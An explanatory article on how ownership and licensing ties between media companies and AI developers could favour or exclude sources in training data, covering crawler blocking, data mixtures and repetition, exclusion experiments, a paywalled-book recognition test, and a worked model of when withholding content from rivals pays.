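# Ties between media owners and AI developers and their effect on training data

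## What does it mean for a media owner and an AI developer to be integrated?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok depend on text, images, audio and video that other people made. Some of their developers also own platforms where people publish. Google owns YouTube, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI owns the social network X. Other developers share an owner or an investor with a news organisation, and many pay publishers to use their articles. Any of these ties could, in principle, affect which sources an assistant draws on. A developer that owns a source may have reason to favour it, and a media owner that has invested in one developer may have reason to withhold its material from others.

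Economists divide a supply chain into upstream firms, which make an input, and downstream firms, which turn that input into a finished product. A steel mill is upstream of a car factory. Here the input is content, the upstream firm is whoever controls access to it (a newspaper, a film studio, a social network), and the finished product is the AI assistant. Vertical integration means that one company controls two successive stages of production, in this case the supply of content and the making of AI models. This is not harmful in itself. A car maker that owns its mill avoids negotiating over steel, but it can also refuse to sell steel to its competitors, or sell it to them late and at a high price. Competition lawyers use the term foreclosure for denying rivals an input, or worsening its price or terms, so that they compete less well. Self-preferencing means that a company treats its own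 content or services better than comparable ones from others.

Any number of developers can copy the same article, whereas a tonne of steel can go into only one maker's cars. A company that trains its own model on its own archive therefore leaves rivals no worse off unless it also shuts them out. Developers have also long taken much of their material without buying it. Peukert, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, recalls that AI firms at first treated data as abundant and in effect free, since website owners seemed little concerned about copying by projects such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Content owners have since asserted their rights, sometimes in court, and access increasingly depends on contracts and payment. The effect of owning or licensing a source therefore depends on what the developer would have done otherwise, which might well have been to copy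 the same text from the open web.

### Training, fine-tuning and grounding

Content enters an assistant by several routes, and a source's importance can vary greatly between them. The assistant is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer has the model predict what comes next in passages from an enormous collection, called the training data, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each error to improve later predictions. The finished model does not store the articles as files, although it can sometimes reproduce passages that occurred often. A source's influence on the model depends partly on its mixture weight, which is the share of the training run that comes from that source. This can differ from the source's share of the available text, because developers run some material through the model several times and skip other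 material.

Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a smaller collection that the developer chooses for a purpose, such as answering questions helpfully or writing in the style of a legal memo. Because the collection is small, a source too small to matter in the main training run can have a noticeable effect here. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, considers the discussion site Reddit especially valuable for fine-tuning because its users keep adding conversation that developers can use to adjust and evaluate a model's behaviour.

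In grounding, the system fetches documents when a user asks a question, gives them to the model together with the question, and bases the answer on them. Unlike training, this does not change the model's parameters. Engineers call the usual technique retrieval-augmented generation. If a user asks how the city council voted last night, training on the local paper's archive will not help, because the training ended before the vote. The system has to fetch this morning's report, and if the paper blocks it, the answer will rest on another outlet or on no source at all. If the user asks instead why the city built a ring road in the 1960s, the paper's archive may well shape the answer through training, even if the assistant never opens the paper's website or names the paper.

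News ages quickly, which is one reason grounding matters so much to publishers. In a large field experiment that Peukert describes, personalised news recommendations no longer had any effect on clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on what each reader had clicked. The experiment concerned click histories, not articles, so it is only a rough guide to how fast a news archive loses value for an assistant.

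The routes also differ in how soon a decision takes effect. A publisher that withdraws from grounding can disappear from new answers almost immediately, while text already used in training keeps influencing the model until the developer replaces that model. Grounding also often produces visible links that outsiders can count, but they have no comparable way to count the text used in training.

Exclusion, the absence of a source from training data or grounding, can therefore affect one without the other. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers (programs that automatically copy web pages) they allow, and an owner may disallow a crawler that collects training data while allowing one that serves search. Licensing deals, however, frequently cover training, fine-tuning, grounding and live use in products all at once, according to Radsch, so readers can't tell from news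 of a deal how the developer uses the articles.

### The ties, from closest to loosest

What makes a tie close is control: who decides what content the developer gets, and who is in a position to refuse.

A media owner and an AI developer are most closely tied when they are part of the same company. xAI bought X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. In the prospectus for its share offering, SpaceX (2026) described both purchases as transactions between entities under common control and placed X and the Grok models in the same business segment. According to Fortune (2025), Musk said the first purchase would combine the two firms' "data, models, compute, distribution and talent". In such a company, management decides what data the model gets, and no outside seller can refuse. Google is in the same position with YouTube, where users upload more than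 500 hours of video every minute. The people who made the videos or wrote the posts have a say only where the company or the law gives them one. Meta trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and, according to Radsch, let Europeans opt out only after a backlash and lawsuits under data protection law.

A company may own a media outlet for reasons unrelated to data. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had bought TBPN, a daily live talk show about technology. It promised that TBPN would continue to choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions, though the show now belongs to OpenAI's strategy department. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned public conversation about AI and the team's marketing skill, and the announcement did not mention training data. TBPN also distributes its programmes through YouTube and X, so two of OpenAI's competitors host recordings of a show that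 OpenAI owns.

A common owner is a person or company that controls a media outlet and also holds a stake or a major business interest in an AI developer, while the two remain separate firms. Jeff Bezos, who bought *The Washington Post* and founded Amazon, is one example. The outlet's managers decide what to sell and the developer's managers decide what to buy. Either side may legally refuse a deal, but a manager might not refuse one that the owner wanted.

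The Ellison family fits the description less well. David Ellison heads Skydance, which owns CBS and acquired CNN on 6 October 2026, according to *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle and was due to own 77.5% of Paramount's parent company under the 2025 purchase, as TheWrap reported in *Larry Ellison Will Hold Controlling Stake in Paramount Global With Skydance Merger*. But Oracle matters to AI because of the cloud computing it supplies, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and a firm does not choose AI developers' training data just by renting them computers.

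A minority stake combined with a licence is a looser tie still. The licence sets out what content the developer may use and on what terms. The stake gives its holder a share of the profits and perhaps a board seat, but not ordinarily the power to order anyone to hand over content, and the publisher's management can still refuse to renew the licence. Oracle's holding in TikTok's US business shows how limited such a stake can be. Axios' *The challenges facing the Ellisons' media empire* (2026) put it at 15%, with an Oracle executive vice president, rather than Larry Ellison, on the venture's board. Reddit is closer to a combination of stake and licence, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a Reddit shareholder when OpenAI licensed the site's posts in 2024, although he, not OpenAI, owned the shares.

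An exclusive licence doesn't require any shared ownership. The publisher makes its choice when it signs, and must then turn other developers away until the contract ends. Under a non-exclusive licence, the publisher can still sell the same articles to others. The developer usually keeps some freedom too, because permission to use a source doesn't by itself oblige the developer to use it.

A licence is a contract, not a form of integration. The parties remain separately owned, the licence covers certain uses for a certain period, and either side may decline to renew it. Radsch, who works at the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, accepts the distinction but thinks it can mislead, because contracts let large developers extend their control over content "without formal vertical integration" and so without the scrutiny that mergers receive from authorities. For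 a rival that cannot get the content, an exclusive licence and a merger may have much the same effect. Microsoft trained its systems on material from its own subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub (a repository of computer code), which in Radsch's view works like a proprietary licence that shuts out other developers.

The strength of the likeness depends on whether the rival can find a substitute. Some scholars Radsch cites argue that it often can, because much proprietary data is neither unique nor irreplaceable. Radsch also reviewed public information on licensing deals and found exclusivity between content provider and developer "extraordinarily rare". Radsch infers that licensed data is unlikely to decide the competition between developers as long as exclusivity stays rare. The finding carries some weight because Radsch is a critic of the large platforms, but most of these contracts are confidential,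 and a review of public information would miss any undisclosed exclusivity clauses.

Companies can also get much the same result without such a clause. Peukert mentions preferential terms, volume discounts and early access. Radsch adds deals that require using a particular cloud provider to access a dataset, and deals that pay publishers partly in AI credits and tools, which makes it harder for them to switch. Reddit made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI, so neither had an exclusive licence. After the Google deal, however, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, and only Google's search engine could index it.

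The loosest tie is a platform's terms of use, which the platform writes alone and everyone else accepts by using the service. Under X's developer agreement (2025), accessing the licensed material counts as consent. Such terms can permit the platform to train on its users' posts while forbidding outsiders to do so. *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune* (Vidonne, 2025) reported in June 2025 that X's developer terms prohibited using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model (a large general-purpose model). Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos violates the site's terms, while using the videos for its own models. Users can refuse by leaving, or by opting out where the platform lets them. An outside developer can stay away, ask for a paid licence, or copy the material anyway and risk a lawsuit.

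This order is a weak guide to the size of the effects. Terms of use come last, but X's ban applies to every outside developer at once, unlike an ordinary news licence. The ban also makes X more valuable to its owner. SpaceX's filing, quoted by Social Media Today, presents Grok's "continuous, proprietary access" to X's data as a competitive advantage.

### The main ties as of December 2026

The year given for each licence in the table is the year it was announced, and "licence" means that the parties have disclosed no exclusive clause covering AI developers.

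| Content | AI company | Kind of tie | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | xAI, maker of Grok | One company, now part of SpaceX | 28 March 2025; SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 |
| YouTube | Google, maker of Gemini | One company | 2006 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Meta, maker of Meta AI | One company | Facebook since its founding in 2004; Instagram since 2012 |
| TBPN | OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT | One company, with a promise of editorial independence | Announced 2 April 2026 |
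| *The Washington Post* | Amazon | Common owner: Jeff Bezos, a major Amazon shareholder | 2013 |
| CBS and CNN | Oracle, a supplier of computing to AI developers | Common owner, in the loose sense of one family: the Ellisons | CBS 2025; CNN 6 October 2026 |
| TikTok's US business | Oracle | Minority stake of 15% | January 2026 |
| Reddit | Google | Licence | 2024 |
| Reddit | OpenAI | Licence | 2024 |
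| News Corp, owner of *The Wall Street Journal* | OpenAI | Licence | 2024 |
| *The Guardian* | OpenAI | Licence | 2025 |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | Licence | 2025 |

The entries in this table show at most what a company is able to do with content, not whether it would gain by doing so or whether anyone has observed it. Two claims need testing. The first is that ties give some sources more weight, so that a developer trains more heavily on a source it owns or licenses, or fetches and cites it more often, than it would without the tie. The second is that ties exclude sources, either because an owner keeps its content from rival developers or because a developer with privileged access to some material leaves out comparable material from elsewhere. Either claim could be true without the other. A non-exclusive licence might raise a newspaper's weight in one model without excluding anyone,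 and X's terms could keep its posts out of rival models even if xAI made little use of them.

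## How does a source gain weight in training data or drop out of it?

A newspaper article goes through several rounds of selection before a model learns from it. The developer makes most of the choices, but the publisher and the companies that host websites also make some. An owner who wanted to favour one source, or keep it from a rival, would have to act in one of these rounds, and some allow much more influence than others.

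### Getting the text

A regional newspaper's report on its city's budget can enter training data either when a crawler copies the web page or when the newspaper delivers the text under a licence. Some developers run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, gathers pages for its public archive.

A publisher can use its robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. OpenAI published instructions for blocking its new crawlers on 7 August 2023, and Google did the same on 28 September, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*. A block does not remove pages that a crawler copied earlier. Common Crawl obeys the robots.txt file in force on the day of its visit (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025), so its archive still holds pages from sites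 that have since blocked crawlers.

Training datasets can retain a substantial amount of text from sites that later blocked crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages that the company Hugging Face selected from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) gathered before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, by August 2025. Developers decide whether to honor these later restrictions by deleting text they already have. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes removing material from every site that had come to refuse popular AI crawlers.

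Licensed material can arrive as a fixed collection or as a stream, which is a feed that continues over time (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026, *The Economics of AI Training Data*). It can include paywalled articles and old issues that no crawler could reach. Someone who controls both a newspaper and a developer has the most direct power at this stage, and could have the newspaper block every other crawler while giving that developer the complete archive.

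### Filtering and duplicates

Web crawlers collect far more text than developers want. For GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, describes a filter that kept pages resembling reference collections OpenAI considered good. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Hugging Face had a language model grade half a million passages for educational value, then trained a simpler program to grade hundreds of millions more. In both cases, the developer chose the standard and software applied it to each page without human review.

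A developer that owns a newspaper could include its articles among the reference texts. Those articles would then pass the filter easily, but so would any other outlet's articles in a similar style, so the filter is an imprecise way to favour one newspaper. It is more effective at excluding a whole kind of writing, even by accident. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which filters against "undesirable" content removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. A list of barred or admitted domains would be a far more precise way to exclude or favour a single outlet.

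Next the developer removes duplicates. OpenAI used fuzzy deduplication, which also catches near-identical documents. If the budget report was an agency story that forty newspapers ran, perhaps one copy is kept, and the software's rules determine whose. An owner could arrange for the software to keep its own newspaper's copy, but would gain little, because the model would learn much the same from any of the forty.

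When a publisher withdraws its site from training data, part of its text can remain through copies on sites it doesn't control. Fan and colleagues removed from FineWeb-Edu every site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. The share of documents containing a run of 50 tokens that also occurred in *New York Times* articles fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were *Times* material that other sites had republished.

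### Weight and repetition

The developer then decides how much of the training run each source will fill. A simple formula connects that share, the mixture weight, to the number of times the model reads the source:

**passes over a source = mixture weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source**

A hypothetical newspaper archive of 5 billion tokens makes up 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token training run if the model trains on it once, and 0.2% if the model does so four times. The three extra passes displace 15 billion tokens of other text, or 0.15% of the run. An owner could thus quadruple the weight of its own newspaper without noticeably displacing anyone else's, and outsiders would have no way to see it.

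A model that trains on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind. Developers long used a rule of thumb of about four passes, based on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeated all the training text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied the more usual situation, in which one scarce source repeats while the rest of the text is fresh. Across more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, the best number of passes could reach 15 to 20. At 20 passes, the invented archive would make up 1% of the run.

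Each further pass is worth less than the one before. Sedova and colleagues express this as an effective size:

**effective tokens = D × [1 + k(1 − e^(−(r−1)/k))]**

Here D is the number of tokens in the source, r is the number of passes, and k is a constant that the researchers estimate from their runs. The first few passes each count almost in full, but with very many passes the effective size levels off at (1 + k) times D. For example, if k were 10, four passes over the 5-billion-token archive would be worth about 18 billion fresh tokens, and 20 passes would be worth about 48 billion instead of 100 billion. The models in these experiments were small (101 to 805 million parameters), and the best number of passes fell as the models grew, so 20 may be too many for a commercial model.

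A developer that trains repeatedly on its own newspaper while leaving out comparable newspapers would probably end up with a worse model than if it used them all. In one experiment, Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the best 1% of a web collection with using a broader selection from the best 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the broader selection gave the lower error, 2.33 against 2.80.

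A change in a source's weight need not have a proportionate effect on what a model learns. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports experiments that mixed a small dataset into a very large one. As the small dataset's share rose, the amount that the model learned from it could jump instead of growing steadily. Raising an archive's share from 0.05% to 0.2% might therefore have almost no effect, or it might be enough for the model to start learning the city's past budgets.

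Developers usually test mixtures on small models before they commit to a large run. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that these tests can mislead because they repeat a small source less often than the large run does. If the invented archive makes up 0.2% of a trial run of 10 billion tokens, the model reads 20 million tokens from it, a tiny fraction of one pass. The developer therefore can't tell from the trial what happens on the fourth pass. Shrinking the archive for the trial as well, here to a sample of 5 million tokens, fixes this because the model again reads it four times.

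Other developers let an algorithm adjust the weights during training. DoReMi is a well-known method of doing this, but its weights fluctuate and settle slowly, according to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026). The paper proposes a statistical method that changes the weights more smoothly. Sources that look most valuable in small trials may not be so at full scale, according to the paper.

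Neither trials nor algorithms rule out favouritism, since somebody still chooses the text used to judge a mixture. *Repetition Mismatch* used Wikipedia articles and biomedical papers for this. If a developer judged mixtures by how well the model predicted text from the developer's own newspaper, it would end up giving that newspaper more weight, and could truthfully say that nobody had set that weight by hand.

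### Two published mixtures

Leading developers now rarely publish the weights they give their data sources, but OpenAI published GPT-3's in 2020. In the table, the shares of collected text are calculated from the token counts, and the other figures are OpenAI's.

| Source | Tokens collected | Share of collected text | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
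| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. For Common Crawl the formula gives 0.60 × 300 ÷ 410, or 0.44 passes, which agrees with the table. For WebText2 it gives about 3.5 instead of the printed 2.9, a gap too large to come from rounding. Still, OpenAI clearly trained the model two or three times on the sources it thought best and left more than half of its filtered Common Crawl text unused. Common Crawl made up only 60% of the tokens used in training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put its share of the training corpus at over 80%, which is correct for the text OpenAI collected.

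WebText2's share of GPT-3's training mix was nearly six times its share of the available text. It consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If someone had linked to the budget report in a Reddit post that reached that score, GPT-3 would have been trained on it about three times. If the report had come in only through Common Crawl and survived the filter, the chance of GPT-3 being trained on it even once would have been slightly less than even. OpenAI used Reddit users' votes as a free measure of quality. It had no licence from Reddit then, and Reddit's management had no part in the choice.

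BloombergGPT bears more directly on ownership because a media company built it. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and runs a large news service, trained the 50-billion-parameter model for its own use in 2023. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) lists the sources of the 709 billion tokens in the dataset. Financial text made up 51.27% of the tokens, and most of it came from financially relevant websites (42.01% of the total). News from other organisations and transcripts of Bloomberg's television broadcasts supplied 5.31%. Articles and analyses written by Bloomberg's own staff supplied 0.70%, or 4.9 billion tokens. Wikipedia's separate entry in the paper's table is almost five times as large.

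Bloomberg also did not make up for the small size of its archive by repeating it. The training run used 569 billion of the collection's 709 billion tokens, which is less than one full pass. At a weight of 0.70%, the formula gives about 0.8 passes over Bloomberg's own writing.

Bloomberg weighted its training data heavily towards finance, not its own articles. Its staff chose which websites were relevant to finance, and those sites supplied two-fifths of the collection. This is one company and an old model, built for customers who wanted to know about markets and had no particular need for Bloomberg's prose. Still, it shows that a media owner with full control of the training data may see little reason to give its own articles extra weight.

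### Late-stage training and fine-tuning

Many developers end the main training run with a phase in which they adjust the parameters in ever smaller steps and train on selected text. Because this phase is short, a modest source can make up a much larger share of it. If the invented archive were included once in a closing phase of 100 billion tokens, it would be 5% of the text, compared with 0.05% for the whole run. The developer's data team chooses the text, and an owner looking for influence at low cost might well start with this phase.

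In the one direct test with news, adding news sites to the training data had little effect. Fan and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens, leaving out every site that refused AI crawlers. They then trained it on 100 billion more tokens, in some versions adding back the excluded news, medical or scientific sites. With news restored, the score on questions about Reuters articles fell from 65.1 to 64.6. With medical sites restored, the score on a test of biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0. But the researchers added each group only in its natural proportion, and an owner trying to tilt the result would presumably add much more.

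Fine-tuning requires even less text. The Norwegian experiments described below used just under 5,000 instructions, which research assistants had annotated. An owner could ask a newspaper's staff to write such examples, and the model might pick up the paper's style or its way of framing an issue. None of the experiments described here tested this by fine-tuning a model on one outlet's work.

### Which sites refuse

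The share of news sites that block AI crawlers depends mostly on which sites are in the sample. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79% of almost 100 top news sites in Britain and the United States blocked at least one training crawler in January 2026. In a broader sample from the news-industry standards body IPTC (*AI preferences and opt-out signals*), 41.3% blocked CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets blocked GPTBot. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), fewer than 10% of top retailers blocked AI crawlers, compared with just under 60% of the top 500 news sites.

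Publishers also block some AI developers more often than others. A BuzzStream study of top British and American news sites, as summarised by Search Engine Journal, found that 62% blocked GPTBot but only 46% blocked Google-Extended, which sites can block to stop Google from training Gemini on their pages. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* found that 39 large publishers fully blocked GPTBot, while only 16 blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Many publishers evidently want to appear in AI search, where readers may see a link, but don't want their work used for training.

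Unreliable news sites block AI crawlers much less often than reputable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, using the same organisation's ratings, found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual standards blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low standards. They also found that 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it appears, since any error in the ratings affects both.

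A site can also refuse to send its pages to a visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler, whatever its robots.txt file says. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused requests sent under ClaudeBot's name. Under the name of another Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Misinformation sites are thus more open than reputable ones, but probably by less than their robots.txt files suggest.

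It is harder to establish whether any of this has changed the training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual standards fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan sites rose. The paper gives several figures for that rise, so its size is uncertain. The collection's average educational quality didn't fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the shift, and much else on the web changed in those five years.

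Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring others, which they attribute to licensing deals. A source can shut out a licensee's competitors even if the licence has no exclusivity clause, as with Reddit and Google's search engine. Still, a blocked crawler doesn't prove that a developer lacks the text. The developer might also have a licence and receive the text as a feed, and FT Strategies points out that robots.txt files do not specify commercial agreements.

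Some sites opt out of AI training because of a platform's default setting rather than the owner's choice. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Between 0.70% and 3.82% of them, depending on the country, opted out. Default settings at hosting companies and shop platforms accounted for 15% to 78% of those opt-outs. One platform, Shoptet, produced about three-quarters of all opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists. Archived copies suggest that it introduced its setting in a single release between August and September 2026. On platforms that set the opt-out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on.

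These were mostly small shops, not newspapers. But a company that hosts many publishers could open or close all their sites to a developer in the same way, by changing one default setting, and the publishers might not notice. Lawenda also found that lists of sites taken from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, because sites that block its crawler rarely get onto the lists. Studies that start from such lists will tend to underestimate refusals.

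### What a model loses without a source

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of exclusion by training otherwise identical models with and without all sites that refused AI crawlers. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Excluding those sites removed 8% of the text. The average score on ten standard tests was 42.5 with the sites and 42.8 without them. The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers altogether, including those that allowed crawling, and the score was 42.6. They saw no drop even on questions about current affairs and political claims, which they attributed to republished articles and other sources that carried the same facts.

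Excluding sites did seem to remove some specific knowledge. On 1,000 questions drawn from *New York Times* articles, the model trained on everything got 28.9% right, the model trained without sites that refused crawling got 27.5%, and the model trained without any news publishers got 27.3%. Fan and colleagues treat this as a real loss, but the difference is only about 15 questions, so chance could explain much of it. The models were also very small, and a larger one might have retained more from the *Times*.

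Norway's government wanted to know how much authors and publishers contribute to AI models, as a basis for possible compensation, so the National Library set up the Mímir project with two universities. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments. The researchers built a base collection of 40 billion words without publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers, and an extended collection of 82 billion words with them. They then trained models of 7 billion parameters on each collection, for the same number of tokens, and tested them on 28 tasks in Norwegian, including grammar, summarising and general knowledge.

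The model with the extended collection scored 6.73% higher than the base model. To find out which material mattered, the team took the base model and trained it further on one type of text at a time:

| Text added to the base model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
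| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced almost the whole gain. The table's figures need some caution because these models also received 10,000 more training steps than the base model they were compared with. But extra training can't fully explain the gain, because then fiction would have helped too.

The advantage shrank considerably under conditions closer to commercial practice. When de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English text, adding the copyrighted material made very little difference. Fine-tuning on instructions also narrowed the gap. They suggest that Mistral 7B had already been trained on so much text that more added little, or that its undisclosed training data included similar material.

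The two sets of experiments can both be right. Fan and colleagues removed news from an English collection in which other pages repeated most of it, while the Norwegian team added newspapers to a much smaller body of text in a language with far fewer substitutes. An owner who withholds a newspaper from a rival developer would therefore do the most harm if the newspaper is in a small language or carries local reporting that nobody else has, and the least if it carries national news in English.

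After the rights holders learned the project's results, some demanded a new interpretation of the agreements under which the library had planned to release its base models. The team had to remove about a billion words of newspaper text and train replacement models, which performed about as well as the originals.

### The O'Reilly test

A developer can also train on text that the publisher never released to it. Few developers disclose their sources, so outsiders have to infer such training from a model's behaviour. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognised paywalled passages from books by O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that had no licence with OpenAI.

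The researchers used a method called DE-COP, a multiple-choice test in which a model has to pick a genuine paragraph out of a set that also contains three paraphrases written by another AI system. They repeated each question in all 24 possible orders, in case a model tended to pick a particular position, such as the first. A high score alone doesn't show that a model was trained on a book, because a capable model can often tell human prose from a paraphrase. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even for books published after its training data ended. The researchers therefore checked whether it scored higher on older books, which could have been in its training data.

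The AUROC score is the probability that a randomly chosen older book gets a higher recognition rate than a randomly chosen newer one, so 0.5 means no difference and 1 means every older book gets a higher rate than every newer one. On paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 0.82, while the smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.54, both close to chance. GPT-4o Mini's low score counts against the idea that older books are simply easier to recognise, because its training data ended at the same time as GPT-4o's. But a smaller model may also retain less of its training data.

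The main weakness is the small sample. The GPT-4o result is based on 24 books, only five of them published after the cut-off, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Two books classed as unseen turned out to be contaminated, though that would more likely hide a difference than create one. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three authors, is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

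Even if GPT-4o learned from these books, the test cannot show how OpenAI obtained them. All of them were in LibGen, a pirate library, but passages might also have come from quotations on other websites or from users who pasted them into ChatGPT. Rosenblat and colleagues call their finding preliminary. They do not consider such tests a substitute for disclosure by developers, which they think the law may have to require.

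## When does it pay an owner to favour its own sources or withhold them from rivals?

A newspaper that refuses to license its articles to an AI developer gives up the licence fee. If the newspaper's owner also owns an AI assistant, the refusal can still be profitable, but only if enough of the developer's users notice the missing articles and switch to the owner's assistant. Competition economists ask whether the company could shut rivals out (ability), whether it would earn more by doing so than it gave up (incentive), and whether competition would suffer (effect). The European Commission set out this test in its 2008 guidelines on mergers between companies that are not direct competitors.

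### What withholding earns and costs

The incentive comes down to a comparison. Withholding pays if

**rival's users × share who leave over the missing content × share of leavers who join the owner's assistant × profit per user > licence fee given up**

In a hypothetical case, a rival assistant has 20 million users, each user is worth $60 a year in profit, and the rival would pay $50 million a year for the articles in the owner's newspaper. If the newspaper refuses and 2% of the rival's users leave as a result, the rival loses 400,000 users. If 30% of them switch to the owner's assistant, it gains 120,000 users and $7.2 million a year, but the newspaper loses $50 million a year. For the owner to break even, about 14% of the rival's users would have to leave over one missing newspaper, which is hard to imagine.

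The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, though. The table changes one assumption at a time, except that the row with three rivals also raises the share of leavers who join the owner's assistant, since they would have fewer alternatives.

| Change to the invented case | Gain | Fees lost | Share of users who must leave to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.2 million | $50 million | 13.9% |
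| Unique content: 15% leave instead of 2% | $54 million | $50 million | 13.9% |
| Few substitutes: 80% of leavers join the owner's assistant | $19.2 million | $50 million | 5.2% |
| Small fee: $5 million | $7.2 million | $5 million | 1.4% |
| Refusal lasts one year, but those who switch stay for five | $36 million | $50 million | 2.8% |
| Three such rivals, all refused; 90% of leavers join the owner's assistant | $64.8 million | $150 million | 4.6% |
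| Owner holds only 10% of the assistant | $0.7 million | $50 million | Impossible |

Withholding is profitable here because the owner gives up only a small fee, even though few users leave the rival. An owner might therefore sell to a large developer but refuse a start-up that could pay little. The owner could also divide the licence. If most of the $50 million is for the archive and only $5 million is for the live feed, the newspaper can sell the archive and withhold the feed, whose absence users would notice soonest.

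In the last row, a common owner holds all of a newspaper and a tenth of an AI developer, so it bears the whole loss of the fee but receives only a tenth of the developer's gain. Withholding would lose money in this example even if all the rival's users left. A common owner with a small stake in the developer therefore has much less reason to withhold than a company that owns both businesses outright.

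Profit per user is the least certain number. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026), using information up to the end of 2025, describes OpenAI as losing money and still without a viable business model. If an assistant loses money on each user, extra users are worth having only for what they may bring in later. People can also use two assistants. Someone who misses the newspaper on a rival's assistant may use the owner's for occasional questions about local politics and the rival's for everything else. That user is worth much less than $60 to the owner.

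A refusal can be profitable without harming competition. A rival that loses 2% of its users still has 19.6 million and can compete much as before. Barnett adds that the theory makes sense only if the excluded rival is at least as efficient as the company excluding it, since otherwise the law would protect a weaker competitor at consumers' expense. That condition is hard to meet in a new industry, because a start-up may become efficient only after it has grown.

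### Why data differs from steel

When a publisher refuses to license its text to a rival AI developer, nearly all of the fee it gives up is a loss, because it has no more text for its own model than before. A steel maker that refuses to supply a rival car factory can use the steel in its own cars. The publisher can recover its loss only by weakening the rival.

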